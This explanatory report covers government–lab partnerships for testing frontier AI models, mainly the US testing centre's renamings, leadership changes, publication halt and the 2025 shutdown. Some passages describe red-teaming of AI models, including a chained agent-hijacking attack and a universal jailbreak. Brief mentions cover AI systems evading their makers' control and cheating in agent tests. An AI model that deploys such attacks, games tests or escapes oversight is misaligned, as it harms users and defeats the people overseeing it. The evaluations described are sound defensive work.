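# How AI labs and governments keep joint research going through funding lapses, political hostility and delay

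## What AI labs and governments do together, and what interrupts it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Since 2024 some of them have let government scientists test their models, often before public release, and have worked with those scientists on safeguards against misuse. In a joint research programme of this sort, a lab and a government body both contribute staff, access, data or money, whatever the programme's legal form.

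Two government bodies do much of this work. The American one is a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

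The companies take part voluntarily and the institutes run on public money. A company can withdraw, funding can lapse, and the political goodwill between the two sides can break down. The eight partnerships examined below help show how the work continues when that happens.

### What each side brings

Only the lab can run its model before release, and after release outsiders normally get only the public version, with its safeguards switched on. The lab also has the computing power to run the model at scale, and it employs the engineers who built the safeguards, the only people who can change them.

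Governments contribute knowledge of threats. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack, and how) as expertise the company gained from its government partners. Only staff with a security clearance may see much of this knowledge. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. A lab that wants its model to refuse dangerous questions about them cannot easily check which answers would help a bomb-maker, because the relevant facts are classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, on an automated filter, called a classifier, that flags suspect conversations. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reported that the filter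 was already running on real traffic and that early data looked good, though the data came from the company and concerned its own product.

Governments also have legal authority, which lets them convene several agencies and give test results official consequences. A June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs security agencies to build classified tests of hacking ability. Companies can run their own hacking tests, but the order leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

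The two sides also want somewhat different things. UK AISI says it aims to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, stressed trust in the company's products and early warning of criminal misuse, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. These aims overlap enough to start a programme, but they may conflict when a test reveals a problem that one side would rather fix quietly and the other would rather announce.

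### One evaluation from start to finish

In pre-deployment evaluation, an outside body tests a model before a company releases it. US CAISI and UK AISI both tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and browses websites for its user, around its release in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the work.

Joint work starts with an agreement. The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. NIST announced that the institute would work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Such an agreement can cover a continuing relationship as well as a single launch. OpenAI and CAISI, for example, had been working together for more than a year when they turned to ChatGPT Agent.

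Next the lab gives the testers access to the model, often with protections reduced or removed. Testers cannot measure a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. From May 2025, UK AISI therefore had "helpful-only" variants, which lack some of the usual guardrails, along with prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and the written reasoning of the internal models that monitor for misuse. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against each layer of defence. Testers have less control over how long they can work with a model. The 2026 executive order provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer plans to share a covered model with other trusted partners.

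The clearest example of how testers use that time is an older one, the joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes three methods. Testers asked the model questions and graded its answers, they gave it software tools and a task to finish on its own, and scientific experts watched it work. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American team with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

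The two teams' hacking tests gave opposite results, so a government that saw only one would have known less about the model than it thought. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and o1 solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks, while the best comparison model solved 46%. The sets were small and different, and the version of o1 tested had trouble using tools, which the testers only partly worked around. Both institutes called the findings preliminary.

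CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release. Its team found two security flaws and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

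UK AISI attacked a prototype of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two met roughly every week until after the release. UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers. Government testers also found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, in Anthropic's system. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards because a patch would have fixed only that one exploit.

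These accounts are good evidence that government testers find real flaws and that labs fix some of them fast, but weaker evidence of how labs treat unwelcome findings. Both companies wrote their own accounts, chose the examples and published on the same day. Neither company describes a finding that delayed a release.

The last step is publishing the results, which does not always happen. The institutes published their o1 results 13 days after the model's release, though UK AISI held back its findings on biology. OpenAI disclosed the ChatGPT Agent flaws itself, about two months after the testing. UK AISI published findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, but CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. When an institute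 stops publishing, outsiders cannot tell from that alone whether it has also stopped testing.

### Research, sales and regulation

A government that does research with a lab may also buy the lab's products, regulate the lab, or both. In joint research, both sides contribute and both use the results. In a sale, the government pays for a service and argues about price and permitted use. Regulation imposes duties on the lab whether or not it agrees.

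The line between voluntary testing and regulation is blurred. The 2026 executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, so testing under it remains voluntary. But the NSA director's power to designate models resembles a regulator's, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check on errors.

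Disputes can also spread across these boundaries. In March 2026 the Pentagon, in a dispute over a sale and how the military could use Anthropic's models, designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from specified government work on security grounds. In April CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* relays a Washington Post report that White House officials had worried about his ties to the company. If the Post's account is right, the dispute led to Burns losing the job. Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI survived in renegotiated form.

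### Three kinds of downturn

A downturn is a period in which a programme faces a funding lapse, political hostility or slow implementation.

A funding lapse occurs when a public body's appropriation (the law that grants it money) expires before a new one passes, leaving it with no legal authority to spend. Much of the US government entered a lapse on 1 October 2025. Unlike after a cut, funding usually resumes, but in the meantime staff may have to stop work that nobody has decided to end. The 2026 executive order on AI testing is "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard condition.

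In a period of political hostility, government officials treat a lab as an opponent and may use their powers against it. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic is an example. Joint work can stop because a senior official wants it to, even if its funding and legal authority are intact.

Slow implementation is a long gap between signing or funding an agreement and doing the work it promised. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced a research agreement with the American centre in February 2025. Their first joint product, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, appeared 20 months later, in October 2026, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Some of that time surely went to ordinary work, since experts had to select the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge had to check them. The dates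 alone are not enough to tell careful work from delay.

Secrecy makes delays even harder to detect. The White House finalised its voluntary hacking tests at the start of August 2026, close to the order's 60-day deadline. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, wrote that an official gave no immediate details of the measures or of how results would be reported. The framework was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the testing was on time, even though the document was.

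Because access is voluntary, a company can also interrupt the work by withholding a model, even when funding and political relations are good. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing a Financial Times account, reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Neither side gave a public reason for the refusal. No budget had lapsed, and the Cabinet Office said that collaboration with Anthropic continued.

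### The legal forms

Five kinds of agreement recur in these partnerships.

- A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation that usually creates no enforceable duty.
- A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a US contract under which a federal laboratory and a company share staff, facilities and results; Scale's agreement is one.
- An "other transaction" is a US agreement, mostly for research and prototypes, that an agency with special permission from Congress can sign outside the ordinary purchasing rules.
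- A procurement contract obliges a supplier to deliver goods or services that the government buys for its own use.
- An umbrella agreement is a treaty-level agreement that settles liability, tax and access once, for every project under it.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a chemistry test in Washington and to a nuclear laboratory in Russia.

1. Who paid? A programme with a single source of money stops when that source does. CAISSI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.
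2. On what legal basis did the work rest? In May 2026 the American centre had no permanent standing in law. Bills to give it one had not passed.
3. What would each side lose by leaving? A lab would lose advice that it cannot buy elsewhere, and a government would lose its early view of new models.
4. Who could stop the work? The answer often includes people outside the partnership, such as a legislature or another ministry.
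5. What continued after the shock? An agreement can stay in force while the testing under it stops, and scientists can keep talking after an agreement has expired.

### Why older partnerships between states belong in the comparison

The US government signed its first testing agreements with AI labs in 2024, so nobody knows yet how such partnerships end. Partnerships between states have longer records. American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories worked together from 1988 to 2016. In the 1990s the United States began paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme, and a science centre in Moscow gave former weapons scientists civilian work. The United States and China signed a science agreement in 1979, and their nuclear laboratories later exchanged visits. The International Space Station and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, both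 had Russian participants when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the weapons work especially, each side had knowledge the other wanted and security reasons not to share it, roughly as an AI lab and an intelligence agency do today.

The comparison is limited because Washington has legal power over an American company that it did not have over a Russian weapons laboratory. It can bar Anthropic from government work, and the dispute can then go to court. By May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, a federal judge had called the designation "Orwellian" and two lawsuits were unresolved. With a Russian laboratory, Washington could withdraw its money and scientists or bargain with Moscow. The older cases are therefore a better guide to how partners arrange money, access and liability than to how much pressure one partner can put on the other. UK AISI falls somewhere between the two, because many of the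 models it most needs to test belong to American companies.

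## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023–2026

President Biden's administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, soon after Biden signed an executive order on the safe development of AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to the government, and the next president can cancel it. Congress had passed no law creating the institute. But the institute was part of NIST, an established agency that has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years, and it stayed there after the order was cancelled.

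### The first agreements and the loss of the order behind them

The institute's agreements with companies were voluntary from the start. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* gives the main terms. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the company on research into how to measure what the models could do and how to judge and reduce the risks.

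The institute soon began publishing work under its director, Elizabeth Kelly. NIST's list of its publications covers joint tests with the British institute, draft guidance for developers on managing risks, and a San Francisco meeting of an international network of similar institutes, which the Commerce and State departments co-hosted.

NIST had presented the two agreements as building on Biden's order and on voluntary promises that AI companies had made to his administration. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute kept its name for more than four months and its agreements for longer. Companies could show their models to government scientists, and NIST could employ those scientists, without an executive order. The order had given the work political backing, which the institute now had to find elsewhere.

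### What the 2025 renaming kept and dropped

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become CAISI. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave the centre six tasks, most of which concerned security or competition with foreign rivals.

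The table compares the 2024 announcement with the six tasks the U.S. Department of Commerce published and with NIST's description of the company agreements in May 2026.

| | AI Safety Institute, August 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Help industry test, secure and make use of commercial AI |
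| Access to company models | Voluntary, before and after release | Voluntary, before and after release |
| Risks to examine | "A range of risk areas" | "Demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons |
| Guidance for developers | Guidelines for safe innovation | Best practices for security, and voluntary standards |
| Foreign AI systems | No stated task | Assess rivals' capabilities, the adoption of their systems and possible backdoors |
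| Work abroad | Give companies feedback together with the British institute | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek American dominance of standards |
| Classified testing | No stated provision | Company agreements support it by May 2026; the centre's own task is to lead unclassified tests |

The centre kept the same access to company models, and the joint programme could not have existed without it. The institute had also been doing security work before Lutnick's statement. Specialists from the NSA and other agencies helped it test OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, half a year earlier. Lutnick made that work the centre's main purpose, when it had previously been one part of a wider mission.

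He dropped the general duty to address the risks of advanced AI. The word "safety" does not appear in any of the six tasks. In mid-2025 the phrase "demonstrable risks" did little to encourage the centre to study dangers that nobody had yet demonstrated, such as a model escaping its developers' control. However, the list of risks is open-ended, and the centre has since published research on cheating in tests of AI agents.

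The British institute is also absent from the six tasks, but the cooperation continued. Both bodies tested ChatGPT Agent that summer, and NIST lists joint work they did after both had changed their names.

Early readers of Lutnick's statement disagreed about how much he had changed the AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also thought the core mission had continued, and credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition.

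The centre's later publications give some support to both sides. The centre kept producing technical guidance, including reports on the statistics of model evaluation and on monitoring AI systems after release, and it stayed in the international network, which took a new name without the word "safety". But its model evaluations changed. In 2024 the institute published a detailed joint report on an American model, o1, within two weeks of its release. The evaluations of named models that NIST lists from after the institute became the centre are of systems from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, most recently in April 2026. The centre wrote about its work with American developers in general terms, but it seems to have become more reticent about individual American models well before anyone in the White House told it to stop publishing.

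A second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed much less. Trump had directed the government to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence*, a general topic page from 2017, used the new term by 30 September 2026. The centre became CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that it refers to NIST staff where the earlier version named a particular NIST laboratory. The official mission therefore doesn't reflect how much happened at the centre in 2026.

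### Five companies and more than 40 evaluations

By the spring of 2026 the programme looked stronger than it had under Biden. On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities.

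NIST said experts from other agencies could join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group the centre convenes. It also said the drafters had made the agreements flexible enough to keep up with fast changes in AI. That flexibility may also make the agreements easier to adapt to new political instructions, but the announcement contains too little of their wording to judge.

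NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by the centre, an impressive number for a small office. The total includes assessments made both before and after models were released, and NIST gave no breakdown. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many unreleased American models the centre had tested, or whether the pace had risen since the renaming.

The centre had also signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. Under the memorandum, the centre helps evaluate AI systems that the government is considering buying. Companies may ignore the centre's advice when testing is voluntary, but they have more reason to listen if the centre is also advising a customer.

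Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May, within weeks of the three new agreements being announced, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing them, without explanation. White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished a new executive order on AI testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Neither report suggests that anyone cancelled the agreements. But a company that had publicly joined the government programme in early May could see by the end of the month that other parts of the government did not want to advertise it.

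### Three leaders in four months

Three people led the centre between April and July 2026. Collin Burns lost the job after four days in April, while his former employer, Anthropic, was in dispute with the Pentagon. His successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first administration. Fall oversaw the May agreements and resigned in July after about three months. His departure became official on 20 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. MeriTalk reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would take over as acting director. Raman still held both posts in November.

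The testing relied on the centre's technical staff as well as its director. Transformer describes these staff as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that testing and research were continuing as before. But the centre lacked a senior person who could argue its case to the rest of the government full-time.

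The White House may have started helping to run the centre at the same time as the trouble over Burns began. On 12 October CNA relayed an article by The Information, a technology news site, in which a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If this account is right, the Commerce Department willingly gave up some of its control. But a Commerce official has an interest in saying so, and CNA could not immediately reach the department or the White House for comment.

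### The halt to published reports

About a week after Trump signed the executive order of 2 June 2026, the Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. The centre could continue its internal evaluations and its work with other agencies. The Journal's sources were anonymous. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI agenda and praised Cairncross for protecting the public while promoting innovation.

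Security and a contest over who controls testing are both plausible motives, and one does not exclude the other. Anthropic's Mythos, a model able to carry out cyberattacks, had alarmed the administration, and a detailed public account of how well such a model attacks computers could help attackers. On control of testing, the Journal reported that some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the new order gave another group work the centre was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same week named security officials, but not the centre, in its section on AI threats.

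The halt was only partial. On 17 July, more than a month after the reported instruction, NIST released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. The centre had compared the model with the best American and Chinese systems. It found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to jailbreaks and AI agent hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but warned that users who run such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards. The assessment was still the only news item on the centre's page after the second renaming.

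An assessment of a Chinese competitor suits the administration's purposes better than one of an American model that the government is about to clear or restrict. A single document is not enough to show that officials approve only convenient reports, but the July release makes it hard to argue that publishing evaluations is too dangerous in general.

Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The instruction had supposedly applied only while officials carried out the June order, and the testing framework the order required was ready by early August. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still described publication as stopped.

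The loss is partly scientific, because researchers have not settled how to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how agents are evaluated, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check whether the final booking is correct, but testers must examine every step to notice a serious mistake the agent made along the way. If the centre publishes its methods for such problems, other researchers can criticise them. A civilian agency could also share its findings with those researchers, but analysts told the Journal that this would probably stop if security agencies gained more control.

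Publication also lets the public judge whether a test had any effect. AP compared the centre with the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The AI centre has never had the power to set binding standards, so its reports were one of the few ways a bad result could embarrass a company into making a change.

### How testing spread beyond the centre

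The June executive order created a second route for testing models by telling security agencies to build classified hacking tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the resulting framework as a set of cybersecurity assessments. The framework appears not to cover biological and chemical risks, which are also among the centre's tasks.

The centre's place in the framework is uncertain because the government has not published the document that would settle it. Transformer cited reports that the centre would be "crucial", and CNA reported that it had a role. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their complaint about a "black-box" process, which they feared would push customers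 towards Chinese models whose supply seemed more predictable. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days and, eventually, a framework in law.

A lawsuit has not made the framework public either. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then wrote to the group declining to produce key documents. There may be good reason to keep individual hacking tests secret, since a developer who saw them could train a model to pass them. That reason applies less to a list of the agencies responsible for the tests.

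On 29 September, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document moved some of the checking to the companies, which promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the standards "morally binding", but the administration has not said how it will monitor them. A company can restrict what a private auditor sees or replace the auditor. It can also refuse a voluntary government test, but it cannot choose a more lenient government to conduct one. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked in the AP report what role remains for government testers if companies hire their own.

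The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, added another group of senior officials who can decide what happens to a test result. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, joined by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and none of the four comes from the Commerce Department. Trump gave the force the job of coordinating policy and meeting outside groups. Neither CBS News nor AP reported that it would test models itself.

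By early summer, the administration had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and had delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on the Anthropic models, but according to Transformer, presidential advisers, the treasury secretary and several business leaders competed to influence it. Fall received a briefing on the technology, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the outcome. If so, the centre did the work its agreements described, but the government made its largest decision of the year about a frontier model mostly on other grounds.

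### The move towards the White House

In October the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leadership closer to where AI decisions are made. AP described a looser arrangement on 8 November, citing two former officials who said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre formally remained part of Commerce, but some of its staff now also answered to the White House.

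A serious argument for such a change is that if the president's advisers decide whether a company may release a model, they should hear from the people who tested it. The controls on Mythos and Fable show how little good technical work achieves when testers are separated from decision-makers. Supporters told AP that closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

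The centre needs more money. It gets $10 million a year and has a $10 million loan, which it can spend over two years, from a federal fund for improving government technology called the Technology Modernization Fund. Transformer therefore put its resources for 2026 at about $15 million. The British institute has six to eight times as much, depending on whether the loan is counted. The White House can arrange staff, computing power or another loan, but Congress decides the annual budget, and members of Congress were already unhappy with the centre's silence. In November AP still gave the annual budget as $10 million, but the change of management was only a few weeks old, too recent to have affected it.

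Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Such interference would be hard to prove because outsiders no longer see the findings. Officials who are hostile to a company could also make an ordinary flaw in its model sound alarming. AP's sources did not allege that either had happened. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to shape the policy. A testing body will find it harder to keep a reputation for nonpartisanship if its results feed directly into political decisions.

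### Did national security save the programme?

The centre outlived Biden's presidency, unlike many of his other AI policies. One explanation is that Lutnick saved it by presenting its work as national security. Republicans could dislike "AI safety", which he associated with censorship and regulation, and still want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether a Chinese system contained a backdoor. The timing fits this explanation, as the institute lost its executive order in January 2025, acquired its new mission in June, and had more company agreements than ever by the following May.

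However, the evidence does not show that the centre needed its new mission to survive. The institute had survived the months between January and June under its old name, and it already had a security programme. Industry also wanted to keep it. OpenAI told officials in 2026 that the centre was important, and in June of that year it publicly called on the government to give it more resources and responsibilities. A lab benefits from dealing with one competent office, particularly if the alternative is several security agencies. Companies and sympathetic lawmakers might have protected the centre even if Lutnick had left its mission alone.

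A less hopeful account is that the agreements survived but the centre's independence and publications did not. The events of 2026 support most of this. Officials outside the centre removed its director, withdrew its announcement, stopped most of its reports and became involved in its management. The centre had always been part of a cabinet department and had no legal protection, so it was never independent of the government. But it had some freedom to reach technical findings and publish them without asking the president's staff, and it lost that freedom.

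The two accounts fit together, because the recasting probably helped cause the later loss. A civilian science agency has a strong claim to run a programme about the science of AI safety. Once the administration had defined the programme as national security work, security officials could claim it, and they brought their habits of secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, made a related point to AP about the Super Intelligence Force. He thought its leadership reflected an attempt to treat model safety as a security matter requiring executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

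The change also affects what a company risks by taking part. In 2024 a lab that let the institute test its model could expect private feedback and perhaps a published report. By the summer of 2026 it had to consider that an unwelcome result might reach officials who could delay the release. Analysts told the Journal that the new process might change how companies plan their launches. A responsible government may want the power to delay a dangerous model. But a voluntary programme depends on companies handing over their most capable systems early, with the safeguards off, and they have less reason to do so if they expect the results to be used against them in ways they cannot predict.

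NIST has not published a new count of evaluations since May, so the claim that testing continues rests mainly on anonymous sources from June and the following weeks. Their accounts are consistent, and there are no reports of a company cancelling its agreement, so the joint work probably continued through the summer. There is less evidence that it continued in the autumn, after Fall had left and the White House had begun to take over the centre's leadership.

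Britain's experience gives some reason to think that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has continued to publish. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none from the American centre. The American centre's senior staff would report to two officials, one of whom, Cairncross, reportedly told the centre to stop publishing.

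## The US government shutdown of 2025 and other breaks in funding

The AI testing centre depends on Congress for its annual budget. On 1 October 2025, four months after the centre became CAISI, much of the US government lost its funding because Congress had not passed a new spending law. The shutdown lasted 43 days, until 12 November. The longest before it had lasted 35 days.

### What happens when an appropriation expires

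The government's financial year begins on 1 October, and Congress has until then to pass 12 annual spending bills. When it is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that lets agencies keep spending at existing levels. If it passes neither by the deadline, agencies that depend on annual appropriations cannot make new financial commitments.

When agencies lose their funding, the Antideficiency Act forces most of their staff to stop work. The act forbids officials to spend or promise money that Congress has not provided. It also forbids them to accept unpaid work, except in emergencies involving human life or property, so a government scientist cannot volunteer to keep a project going. In October 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) warned its employees that anyone on furlough (compulsory leave without pay) who even answered a work email would break the law and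 could face discipline. They had until 1:30 p.m. on the first day to log off.

Agencies sort their employees into three groups, as the Washington Examiner's *Federal agencies release government shutdown closure plans* explains. Furloughed employees go home. "Excepted" employees, such as those who protect life and property, keep working but receive no pay until the lapse ends. The third group works as usual because its money comes from a source that hasn't expired, such as fees or a law that provided funds for several years.

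Whether work under a contract or grant can continue through a lapse depends mainly on whether the agency committed the money beforehand. The Department of Commerce's *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* (2021) allowed the department to keep paying for commitments it had made before a lapse. A contractor can therefore keep working until that money runs out, as long as the next step doesn't need a federal employee's approval. The agency cannot sign new contracts or add money to old ones during a lapse. *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown* (Zhang, 2025) reported that most research inside government stopped across the science agencies, while university scientists could continue with grants they already had.

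Joint work suffers more than grants do. Zhang relayed guidance from COGR, an association of research institutions, that academics working in federal laboratories, or under cooperative agreements or joint awards, might feel the effects first. An AI lab that works with government testers is in much the same position. It has no grant to keep spending, because it relies on the time of government staff, who have to go home during a shutdown.

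### The Commerce Department and its AI centre

The Commerce Department planned to furlough about 81% of its staff, or roughly 34,711 people, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chips, Export Control Programs Continue as Government Shutters* (2025). NIST expected to keep a larger share of its staff, 1,183 of its 3,426 employees, or 34.5%, Friedman (2025) reported in *Shutdown plans*. Both agencies' figures come from plans made before the shutdown, so the number of people at work in late October may have been different.

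The Commerce Department's plan mentioned the AI centre by name. Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* (2025) reports that most research at NIST would stop, but "certain activities" of the centre "may continue" if their funding came from outside annual appropriations. Commerce also kept its critical national security functions open, according to its notice of the 2025 lapse, and Lutnick had made security the centre's main purpose that June. But the passage Axios quoted did not give security as a reason to keep the centre working.

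There is almost no public record of what the centre did next. Axios did not report which activities had their own funding or how many people they employed. It did report that many of the centre's employees had lost their jobs earlier in the year. NIST's later count of evaluations is undated, so it would not reveal a gap in the autumn of 2025. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived, since both were in force the following May, but how much testing took place under them during the shutdown is unknown.

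The harm would have depended on what the companies were doing at the time. Furloughed testers could not have sent a warning like the one that led OpenAI to fix ChatGPT Agent quickly that summer. A company planning an October launch would have had to wait for them, launch without them or rely on UK AISI, which the British government funds.

The White House also used the lapse to pressure programmes it disliked. In a late September memo, its budget office told agencies to consider permanent layoffs in any programme that lost its annual funding in the lapse, had no other source of money and did not fit the president's priorities (OMB, 2025). During previous shutdowns, officials had expected interrupted work to resume, but the budget office was now asking them to consider ending some of it. Zhang noted that NASA planned to fund research after the shutdown only if it was "aligned with presidential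 priorities".

Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported about 600 layoffs at the Commerce Department, based on a court filing by the budget office, but a department official said the number was closer to 440 and could not explain the difference. Fewer than 40 were at NIST, about 1% of its staff. The department's export control bureau lost some of the people who dealt with Silicon Valley and answered companies' questions about the rules. A judge temporarily blocked layoffs within two weeks of the start of the shutdown, but employees who have received dismissal notices may still look for other jobs. That is a particular risk for an AI testing centre, because its staff have skills that AI companies want.

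The Department of Commerce (2025) had to issue a second round of furlough letters on 31 October, after the first 30 days of the lapse.

### Laboratories that contractors run

The Energy Department was better prepared for a short lapse. Some of its appropriations do not expire after a year, so it can carry unspent money into the next. In its plan, the department expected "no disruption" for up to five days, according to Barber (2025), in *DOE can keep running for up to five days before big changes*. After that, it would furlough about 8,100 employees and keep about 5,707, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NRC prepare for government shutdown* (2025).

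Most of the department's scientists do not appear in those numbers. Contractors run nearly all of its national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Sandia, which design nuclear weapons. These contractors employ the scientists and can pay them from money the department committed earlier. NIST's scientists are mostly federal employees, so the Antideficiency Act applies to them directly.

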